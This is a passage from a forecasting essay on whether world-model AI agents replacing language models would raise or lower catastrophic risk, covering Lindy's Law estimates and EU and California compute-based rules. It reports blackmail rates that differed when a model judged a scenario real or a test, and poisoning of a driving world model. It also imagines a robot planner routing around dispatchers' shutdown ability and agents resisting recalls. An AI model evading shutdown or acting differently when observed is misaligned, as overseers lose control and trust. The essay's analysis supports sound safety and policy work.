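These views give a very different forecast from the one most people associate with the objection. Suppose p is zero and world-model agents have a 5% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2045. In the interview, Byrnes reluctantly put the overall chance of an AI catastrophe at 90%, so suppose D_W is 0.9. The risk is then 4.5% by 2030 and 54% by 2045. His near-term forecast would be about the same as in the earlier example for someone who thinks language models will probably suffice.

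Byrnes's estimates deserve less weight than measurements would, because his compute figure rests on his opinions about what the brain computes, which he defends elsewhere, and he presents the person-years figure as a guess. The existence of brains shows that an efficient learning algorithm is possible, but not that people will find it soon or that its first working version will need little compute.

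### What Byrnes said after coding agents improved

Byrnes said in the 2026 interview that, if forced to guess beforehand, he would have underestimated how much language models could do. He used to say they would plateau, but he stopped using that word because they keep improving. He now says there are particular things they will never do as well as people.

The most important of these is building new ideas on other new ideas for a long time. Byrnes imagines sealing millions of language models in a data center for thousands of years, with a virtual world to explore but no new training data. He doubts they could invent language, science and a global economy, as humanity did. A model can hold new ideas in its context window, the text it is currently working with, but he thinks lasting progress requires an AI system to keep changing its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned.

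This claim is narrower than the objection requires. A group of agents doesn't have to reinvent civilization to attack a power grid, and when the interviewer made a similar point, Byrnes said he didn't have a strong opinion. He leaned toward thinking that language models couldn't take over the world, and he said they couldn't wipe out humanity and then run the world on their own. Many lesser catastrophes would still be possible, which is a reason to include a residual risk of about 2%, as above.

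Byrnes also questioned whether language models would stay relatively safe if they overcame this weakness. An AI system can't create a new field of knowledge by imitating people, because nobody has written about that field yet. It would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep, and Byrnes thinks the only workable way is to keep those that lead to good results. He expects many rounds of such selection to wear away the friendly habits the model learned from people. If he is right, D_L should rise with the abilities that would make language models suffice. At a D_L of 22.5%, the risk by 2045 would be 18% whatever the value of p.

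### Replies from people who expect slower change

A reply to *Foom & Doom 1* argues that weaker versions of the new approach would come first and would be useful. Developers would probably combine them with language models, so progress might continue the existing trend or speed it up instead of jumping. Developers could also have the new system imitate human text to get useful results sooner, even though brains don't learn that way.

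The commenter also doubts that a simple idea leads quickly to a finished system. A 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, but getting from the basic idea to today's models still took years of research. Chess and Go programs also took many years to pass through the range of human ability. The commenter estimates that AlphaZero needed roughly 30 to 300 times as much computing power to go from a skilled human's level to far beyond the best player.

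How hard it is to multiply computing power by 300 depends on the starting point. If Byrnes is right that one graphics card is enough to reach human level, the increase would take a few hundred cards, which many companies already own. If the first human-level version fills one of the world's largest data centers, the same increase could take years of construction. The commenter expects something closer to the second case. In this view, someone would use a much bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

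The commenter's objections seem strong only if the first versions are profitable or inefficient, and neither is certain. But developers have good reasons to reuse language models, and several world-model projects already do. So a gradual, visible change seems more likely than one within a single training run, though a two-year change would still be very fast for governments and safety researchers.

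The speed of the change affects the forecast mainly through D_W. If engineers had several years to study weaker versions, they could find failures while they were still small, and D_W might be much lower than 30%. If D_W were below about 13%, accepting the objection would lower the estimated risk through 2045 as well as through 2030.

### How long do new paradigms take?

Some people find the objection comforting even if they accept that a successor to language models would be dangerous. One commenter on Byrnes's essay argued that neuroscientists have studied the brain for a long time without finding its core algorithm, so if language models stall, there is no particular reason to expect a replacement within five or ten years. Another replied that experiments have only recently become cheap, and roughly estimated that matching the computing a human brain does in a lifetime cost about $200,000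 in 2025 and would cost about $30,000 in 2030.

In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander tries to estimate how long the missing advance will take. He asks when, in the skeptics' view, AI research went wrong. LeCun wants to replace language models but keep deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers. The missing advance might therefore be as big as the transformer, the 2017 network design that language models use. A more demanding skeptic might want an advance as big as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010.

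He then applies Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb according to which something that has lasted for T years will probably last about T more. In its usual form, the chance that it ends within the next t years is

t / (T + t)

The chance is one half when t equals T and one quarter when t is a third of T. The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the chance of an equally important advance within three years is 25%. Deep learning was 16 years old, so an advance as important as that has a 25% chance of arriving within about five years. Alexander points out that people who expect language models alone to be enough often give similar dates.

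The same formula gives estimates for the dates used earlier.

| Size of the missing advance | Age in 2026 | Chance by 2030 | Chance by 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As big as the transformer | 9 years | 31% | 68% |
| As big as modern deep learning | 16 years | 20% | 54% |

Lowering p increases the near-term risk when A_W is above 17%, and both figures for 2030 are above that. If A_W is 31%, for example, the risk by 2030 rises from 6.3% to 8.0% when p is lowered from 0.7 to 0.3.

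These are only the chances of a discovery, though, and turning a discovery into a capable agent takes time. It took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT. Alexander replies that developers spent most of that time building up computing power, which they now have. If the next delay were only two years, the chances of a capable agent by 2030 would be 18%, which is above the threshold, and 11%, which is below it. Forecasters therefore can't be confident that the objection lowers even the near-term risk.

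Lindy's Law is also crude, because it uses only the age of the last advance and ignores everything else known about the problem. Even if an advance as important as the transformer arrives, it might not be the one that dangerous agents need, or they might need two. Alexander thinks the rule is more likely to overestimate the wait, because the number of AI researchers has grown at an unprecedented pace. His argument shows that a new paradigm could arrive soon enough to matter for plans people are making now, though it doesn't establish that 31% is correct.

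Alexander and Byrnes also disagree about who would build the dangerous AI. Alexander expects the leading laboratories to stay with language models for as long as more computing power keeps producing better results. If the results stopped improving, he expects the laboratories to spend a few months trying alternatives that researchers had already proposed, and then progress would continue from where it left off. The risk would then come from a different technology at the same companies. Byrnes expects a small group with little money to build it. If he is right, the risk would move to different institutions as well as a different technology.

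### The two routes affect each other

The formula treats the arrival of world-model agents as independent of how good language models become. That can't be quite right, because language-model agents are getting better at AI research, as METR's tests showed, and can help develop the systems that replace them. Alexander also expects the research workforce to grow faster once AI systems can contribute.

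If AI made research 1.5 times as fast, four years would bring six years' worth of progress. Lindy's Law would then give a 40% chance by 2030 of an advance as big as the transformer, up from 31%, and a 27% chance of one as big as deep learning. In the invented example, raising A_W from 10% to 20% would reverse the near-term result, so that lowering p from 0.7 to 0.3 would raise the risk by 2030 from 5.3% to 5.7%.

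Byrnes disagrees that the effect will be so large. He compares language models to earlier aids such as programming libraries and search engines, and doesn't expect them to find the new approach more or less by themselves. He adds that his work would change little if they did, because he studies what happens after the discovery.

The reason p fell also matters. Suppose a forecaster lowers p because language models write excellent code and run experiments well but remain poor at handling the physical world. The models would still be useful assistants to a team building a JEPA, so A_W should stay the same or rise. But if p falls because language models prove unreliable at research in general, A_W should fall too. With p at 0.3 and A_W at 5%, the risk by 2030 would be just over 2.5%. Two forecasters could therefore agree on p and still disagree about whether the risk had fallen.

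A larger problem is that the formula counts only one route at a time. When language models suffice, it leaves out world-model agents, as if success with language models prevented anyone from building them. An alternative is to assume that the world-model route proceeds whether or not language models suffice, with the same chances of arrival and danger, and that its dangers are independent of those from language models. The next table compares the two assumptions as p falls from 0.7 to 0.3.

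| Assumption | Risk by 2030 | Risk by 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| Language models prevent the world-model route if they suffice | 4.4% → 3.6% | 11.0% → 15.0% |
| The world-model route proceeds either way | 6.4% → 4.5% | 22.6% → 20.0% |

Under the second assumption, forecasts of risk should fall at both dates if the objection is right, because one danger disappears and the other stays the same. The long-term risk rises only if capable language models would have kept the more dangerous systems from being built or from doing harm. They might have done so by making the alternatives unprofitable, which fits Alexander's expectation that laboratories will avoid new paradigms while the old one works. Safe and capable language-model agents might also have helped defend against the more dangerous systems.

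Neither assumption looks right on its own. AMI Labs raised its money while language models were improving quickly, so success with language models doesn't stop the search for alternatives. But if language models could run factories and laboratories well, there would be less reason to pay for an alternative. So if the objection is right, I am more confident that a large long-term risk remains than that the risk increases.

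### What does the forecasting record say about the objection?

p should depend partly on how well people who doubt language models have predicted the models' progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Someone who took their six-month predictions to mean six to 18 months would have done well.

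Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that it had solved hundreds of other open problems by October. Todd had given a 7% chance of this happening by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few who predicted such progress, and Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy."

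Forecasters also underestimated progress in programming. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming test, by the end of 2026. That was well above the average forecast, but AI reached 53% by the end of 2025. Most forecasters on the same panel expected METR's time horizon, measured at an 80% success rate, to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April.

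Some forecasts were accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines a survey that asked people to predict benchmark scores at the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. For OSWorld, which tests simple computer tasks, the median forecast was 60%, and the result was 72.6%. The clearest miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

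Forecasters did better on the wider economy. Todd and most others expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now, and there have been none. We would expect this if language models lacked something that most jobs require. But companies can also be slow to adopt technology that works, so this is weak evidence for the objection.

How far this record should move p depends on what a given version of the objection predicted. Suppose a forecaster starts with p at 0.3 and thinks that such progress in mathematics had a 60% chance of happening if language models suffice and a 20% chance if they don't. The ratio of these chances is 3, and by Bayes' rule the forecaster should multiply the odds on p by it:

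(0.3 / 0.7) × 3 = 1.29, so the new p is 1.29 / 2.29 = 0.56

LeCun could reasonably say that the second probability was higher than 20%, because he exempts mathematics and code from his claim. If it was 50%, p would rise only from 0.3 to 0.34. Marcus can't use this reply for a forecast he called a fantasy. Byrnes also doubted that language models could go far into territory that nobody had written about. Solved open problems count more against that doubt than against his prediction about centuries of work in a sealed data center.

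The record supports a modest increase in p for agents that work with software, and a much smaller one for agents that have to understand factories or people. It also gives skeptics a reason to be less confident in long timelines for the alternative, since people who underestimated the pace of one kind of AI may underestimate another. That inference is weak, though, because forecasters can extrapolate a rising benchmark score but have no comparable trend for a discovery that hasn't happened.

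### What should change the estimates?

The following observations would be useful because they are more likely under some values of the inputs than under others.

| Observation | Change to the forecast |
|---|---|
| A language-model agent runs a business or laboratory for months with almost no help | Raise p |
| Such an agent masters an unfamiliar robot body or a newly invented programming language within weeks, without special training | Raise p |
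| Language models keep improving at work that software can check but not at work that needs judgment | Lower p |
| Language models have still not automated most AI research by the early 2030s | Lower p sharply |
| A world-model planner reaches goals hours away in buildings it has never seen | Raise A_W |
| A world-model planner finds subgoals that don't look like progress, as in the button puzzle that defeated LeWAM | Raise A_W |
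| A small team matches a large language model at practical work with a tiny fraction of the computing power | Raise A_W and, because there would be less warning, D_W |
| A leading laboratory moves most of its computing power from language models to another approach | Lower p and raise A_W |
| World-model planners still can't look more than a few seconds ahead after several more years of heavy investment | Lower A_W |

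The second row comes from examples Byrnes gave in the interview. He guessed that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, would be worse than he would at using a complicated programming language that he had spent a year inventing and kept off the internet. He also expected a language model to do badly if it had a month to learn to control an oddly shaped robot through a joystick. Researchers could run these tests now, and they would cost much less than founding a company.

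Some results would justify a bigger change than others. Suppose there is a 40% chance that some agent will run a small company for a year without help by 2030 if language models suffice, and a 5% chance if they don't. If this happened, p, the probability that language models suffice, would rise from 0.3 to 0.77. If it didn't, p would fall only to 0.21, because there is a 60% chance of that even if language models suffice.

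World-model research is harder to track by its products. Byrnes compares language models to airplanes and the next kind of AI to a rocket. A better heat shield would be progress toward a rocket, but it wouldn't improve any airplane or earn much money in the meantime. H-JEPA's planning in layers could be such a component. A forecaster who waited for AMI Labs to report large revenues before raising A_W might therefore learn of the most important progress last.

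## Would current oversight notice the change?

Current oversight would probably notice a world-model agent that a large AI company built around a language model, but it could easily miss one that a small team built with little computing power. The main European and Californian rules for advanced AI cover models based on their training compute, and the European test also depends on what a model can generate. Machinery rules apply to a robot whatever kind of AI controls it, but they are meant to prevent injuries, not to detect an agent that evades human control.

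### Which models count as advanced AI

The EU's AI Act places special duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, such as documenting how they trained them. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk." Its provider must then also test it for dangers, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

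The Commission chose these outputs because it thinks that language lets a model communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that "no other modality confers such a wide range of capabilities." LeCun thinks the ability to predict the results of actions matters more than the ability to write. If he is right, the test leaves out the more important ability.

*California SB 53* (2025), the state's law on frontier AI, covers models designed for general use and trained on broad data with more than 10^26 operations. It does not specify what kind of output a model must produce to be covered. Developers must publish basic facts about each new covered model and report critical safety incidents. Developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before must also publish a safety framework and regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic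 risk from internal use.

| System | More than 10^23 FLOP? | Output in the European test? | EU general-purpose model? | SB 53 frontier model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel, a small JEPA for robot control | No | No | No | No |
| Genie 4, a video simulator | Almost certainly | Yes | Probably | Only if above 10^26 |
| Hypothetical agent trained on one gaming card | No | Perhaps | Only by exception | No |

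LeWorldModel trains in a few hours on a single graphics processor. At 10^15 operations a second, a processor would perform fewer than 10^20 in a full day, less than a thousandth of the European threshold. V-JEPA 2 is much larger, but neither model outputs language or pictures. The Commission's examples of models outside the definition include ones that only play video games or only model physical systems, even at 10^24 FLOP. Excluding such a model seems reasonable if it can only make a robot move cups.

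Genie 4 fits the European test well because it generates video from text. A simulator like Dreamer 4's, which also generates video but takes key presses instead of text, might not fit.

The hypothetical agent is the kind Byrnes expects. A gaming card that does 10^14 operations a second would need about 32 years to reach the European threshold and about 32,000 years to reach California's.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a smaller model still counts under the European test if it is unusually general and competent at many tasks, and that the Commission can also designate a model as a systemic risk if it matches the most advanced ones. SB 53 has no such exceptions, so a model below 10^26 operations is not a frontier model however capable it is. But the Commission would have to learn about the agent before it could use its powers, and the AI Act's definition excludes models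 that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. Byrnes expects superintelligence to arrive at about that stage.

Compute is also a poor way to detect when a predictor has been turned into an agent. Under the Commission's guidelines, a customer who modifies a general-purpose model becomes responsible for it as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Adding a planner and an objective uses almost no compute.

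A hybrid of a world model and a language model would be much easier to catch because it could generate language, which is one of the outputs in the European test. If a dangerous agent is most likely to come from a large laboratory that combines the two approaches, the existing rules would probably cover at least the agent's language model.

### Rules for robots and high-risk uses

A company that sells robots in Europe has to follow machinery law, even if its AI model is too small or too narrow for the general-purpose rules. The Machinery Regulation will replace a 2006 directive on January 20, 2027. IBF Solutions, a product-safety consultancy, quotes its requirement that manufacturers assess foreseeable hazards from a machine's "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic." The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that the regulation lists safety components that learn this way among the machinery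 that needs stricter assessment. A delivery robot would probably need that assessment if it updated its world model after every action, as AdaJEPA does, and relied on that model to avoid pedestrians.

The AI Act's own requirements for high-risk AI, such as risk management and human oversight, will reach robots later. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since July 27, removed machinery from the products to which those requirements apply directly. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation that apply by August 2, 2028, so the new machinery rules could be in effect for about 18 months without them. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) notes that general safety requirements still hold in the meantime, but that the value of the AI requirements will depend on how the Commission writes them.

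Other high-risk rules depend on what people use an AI system for. They apply from December 2, 2027 to listed uses, such as hiring and critical infrastructure, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. Replacing a language model with a JEPA would not exempt a hospital system from these rules, so they are better suited to a change of technology than the compute thresholds are.

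Current oversight rules are less suited to an agent that avoids control. Under the Omnibus, AI that only improves performance or convenience is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A manufacturer might therefore treat a delivery robot's route planner as just a way to save time. If the planner learned to favor routes through a tunnel where dispatchers can't switch robots off, nobody would be hurt at first, and the manufacturer might never have had to check for that behavior.

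### What outside evaluators could inspect

Outside evaluators now work inside leading language-model developers. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that six people from METR had access similar to its employees', and OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organizations in November. Outside investigators could reconstruct much of the Hugging Face break-in because the agents had left thousands of written messages.

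It is unclear whether AMI Labs, World Labs or Ineffable Intelligence gives evaluators similar access. AMI Labs' promise of guardrails is vague and the model card for Atlas is missing. These companies may still have safety frameworks, but SB 53 doesn't require a company to publish one if its models stay below the compute threshold. World Labs now belongs to AMD, whose revenue is far above the law's $500 million threshold, so for World Labs, too, the requirement depends on compute.

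Tran (2026) points out in *National Security and Policy Implications of World Models*, a July paper from the nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology, that existing AI safety tests were developed mainly for systems whose outputs and reasoning people can read. Nobody can read a JEPA's predictions this way, so even an evaluator with access may discover a flaw only when a robot using the model does something wrong.

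Nabla, AMI Labs' partner in healthcare, is more optimistic. According to Tran, it expects systems with an explicit internal state to leave a clear audit trail. Engineers could record every plan a planner considered and the penalty it assigned to each. But the record might show only that one plan had a penalty of 11 and another 14, without showing that the plan with the lower penalty involved hiding from a dispatcher. Researchers can sometimes work out what a JEPA's numbers mean, as Klindt and colleagues did for a simulated arm, but a dispatcher's ability to intervene is much harder to label than the angle of a joint.

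Evaluators would also have to test the whole agent because, as Wang and colleagues write, safety "cannot be inferred from predictive accuracy alone." They trace errors through six stages, from the data a system receives to the feedback that changes its later behavior. In their example, a robot loses track of an obstacle it can no longer see. Its model predicts a clear path, its planner chooses that path, and a delay in acting leaves too little time to stop. An evaluator who tested only the planner might find that it had correctly picked the best of the predicted paths.

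Tran also warns that an agent with a better model of reality might be better at recognizing tests. In an Anthropic experiment Tran cites, Claude resorted to blackmail 55.1% of the time when it concluded that the scenario was real, and 6.5% of the time when it concluded that it was being tested. This is evidence about language models. Today's JEPA planners don't model evaluators at all, so the warning applies to their successors.

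### Gaps in American rules

Tran offers policymakers questions instead of formal recommendations, including which American rules cover world models at all. The standards agency NIST wrote its risk profile for generative AI mainly with language models in mind. A Defense Department manual requires testing of autonomous systems under hostile conditions, but it doesn't require checks of the simulated world in which a system learned. Regulators of aviation, medical devices and nuclear power each cover some possible uses of world models.

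The lack of checks on simulated training could matter in practice. In an attack published in February 2026, researchers altered the inputs to a world model that generates driving videos. The resulting videos still looked normal, but training on them worsened planning performance by roughly 20%. Testing the finished driving software could reveal the problem, but only if the tests included the situations that the attack had distorted.

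Tran suggests that regulators may have to rely more on recalls, liability and monitoring after release. Tran also mentions monitors that can intervene while a system runs. These tools suit defective robots, but they would work less well against a capable agent that resisted a recall, so they can't replace safeguards that developers put in place before release.

It is also unclear whether agencies used to dealing with a few language-model developers can keep up with robotics companies and manufacturers that have their own data. Tran argues that the frontier of AI may be splitting into several, each led by different companies. If so, an agency that watched only the largest computing clusters would miss some of these companies.

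The paper's security warnings are more speculative. A general world model might let a state develop weapons with less physical testing, or help attackers work out how to damage a factory once they had broken into its control systems. The published JEPA planners are far from being able to do either.

### Can anyone regulate small-scale research?

Byrnes worries most about researchers who experiment with small models and publish their papers and code. He argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that the next kind of AI will come from them, and he considers regulation of their work so unlikely that he calls discussing it a waste of time. Once the method is known and developed, he expects tens of thousands of people or groups around the world to be able to train a superintelligence. Monitoring giant data centers would then help only slightly.

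Byrnes also worries that public criticism of language models helps the people trying to replace them avoid scrutiny, because they can tell campaigners for a pause in AI development that they dislike language models too. He observes that these researchers often describe their work with reassuring words such as "controllability" and "robustness," and he thinks most of them are sincere but mistaken. AMI Labs used similar words in its launch statement, though that doesn't show that LeCun is wrong about guardrails. If legislators accepted the missing-world-model objection and still wrote rules only for language models, those rules would not cover the programs that the relocation claim identifies as dangerous.

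There is, however, a good case for waiting to regulate these programs. Nobody knows yet which measurable features of a world-model agent would best predict danger. A compute threshold low enough to cover LeWorldModel would also cover many student projects. The Commission changed its threshold after a public consultation because it decided that small research models from academic groups and nonprofits did not represent what the law should cover. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes SB 53 as a way to build evidence for later regulation "without freezing a technology." California's legislators wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies but acknowledged that those companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

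This case is much weaker against modest measures. SB 53 encourages but does not require frontier developers to report critical incidents involving their smaller models. A wider duty to report serious incidents would put little burden on a careful company, because it would apply only when something had gone wrong. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definition of a frontier model. It could propose an exception like Europe's for unusually capable small models.

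Open publication gives regulators some warning. Anyone can read how far ahead published JEPA planners can plan, and a jump from seconds to hours would be hard to overlook. But companies may publish less as their results become more valuable, and AMI Labs already keeps its product plans private. Publication also spreads the method, and Byrnes thinks this would make a sudden change even faster.

Legislators who started only after the decisive paper appeared could be too late, even if that change took four years rather than the two Byrnes allows for it. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its requirements for AI in machinery are not due to apply until four years later, in August 2028.
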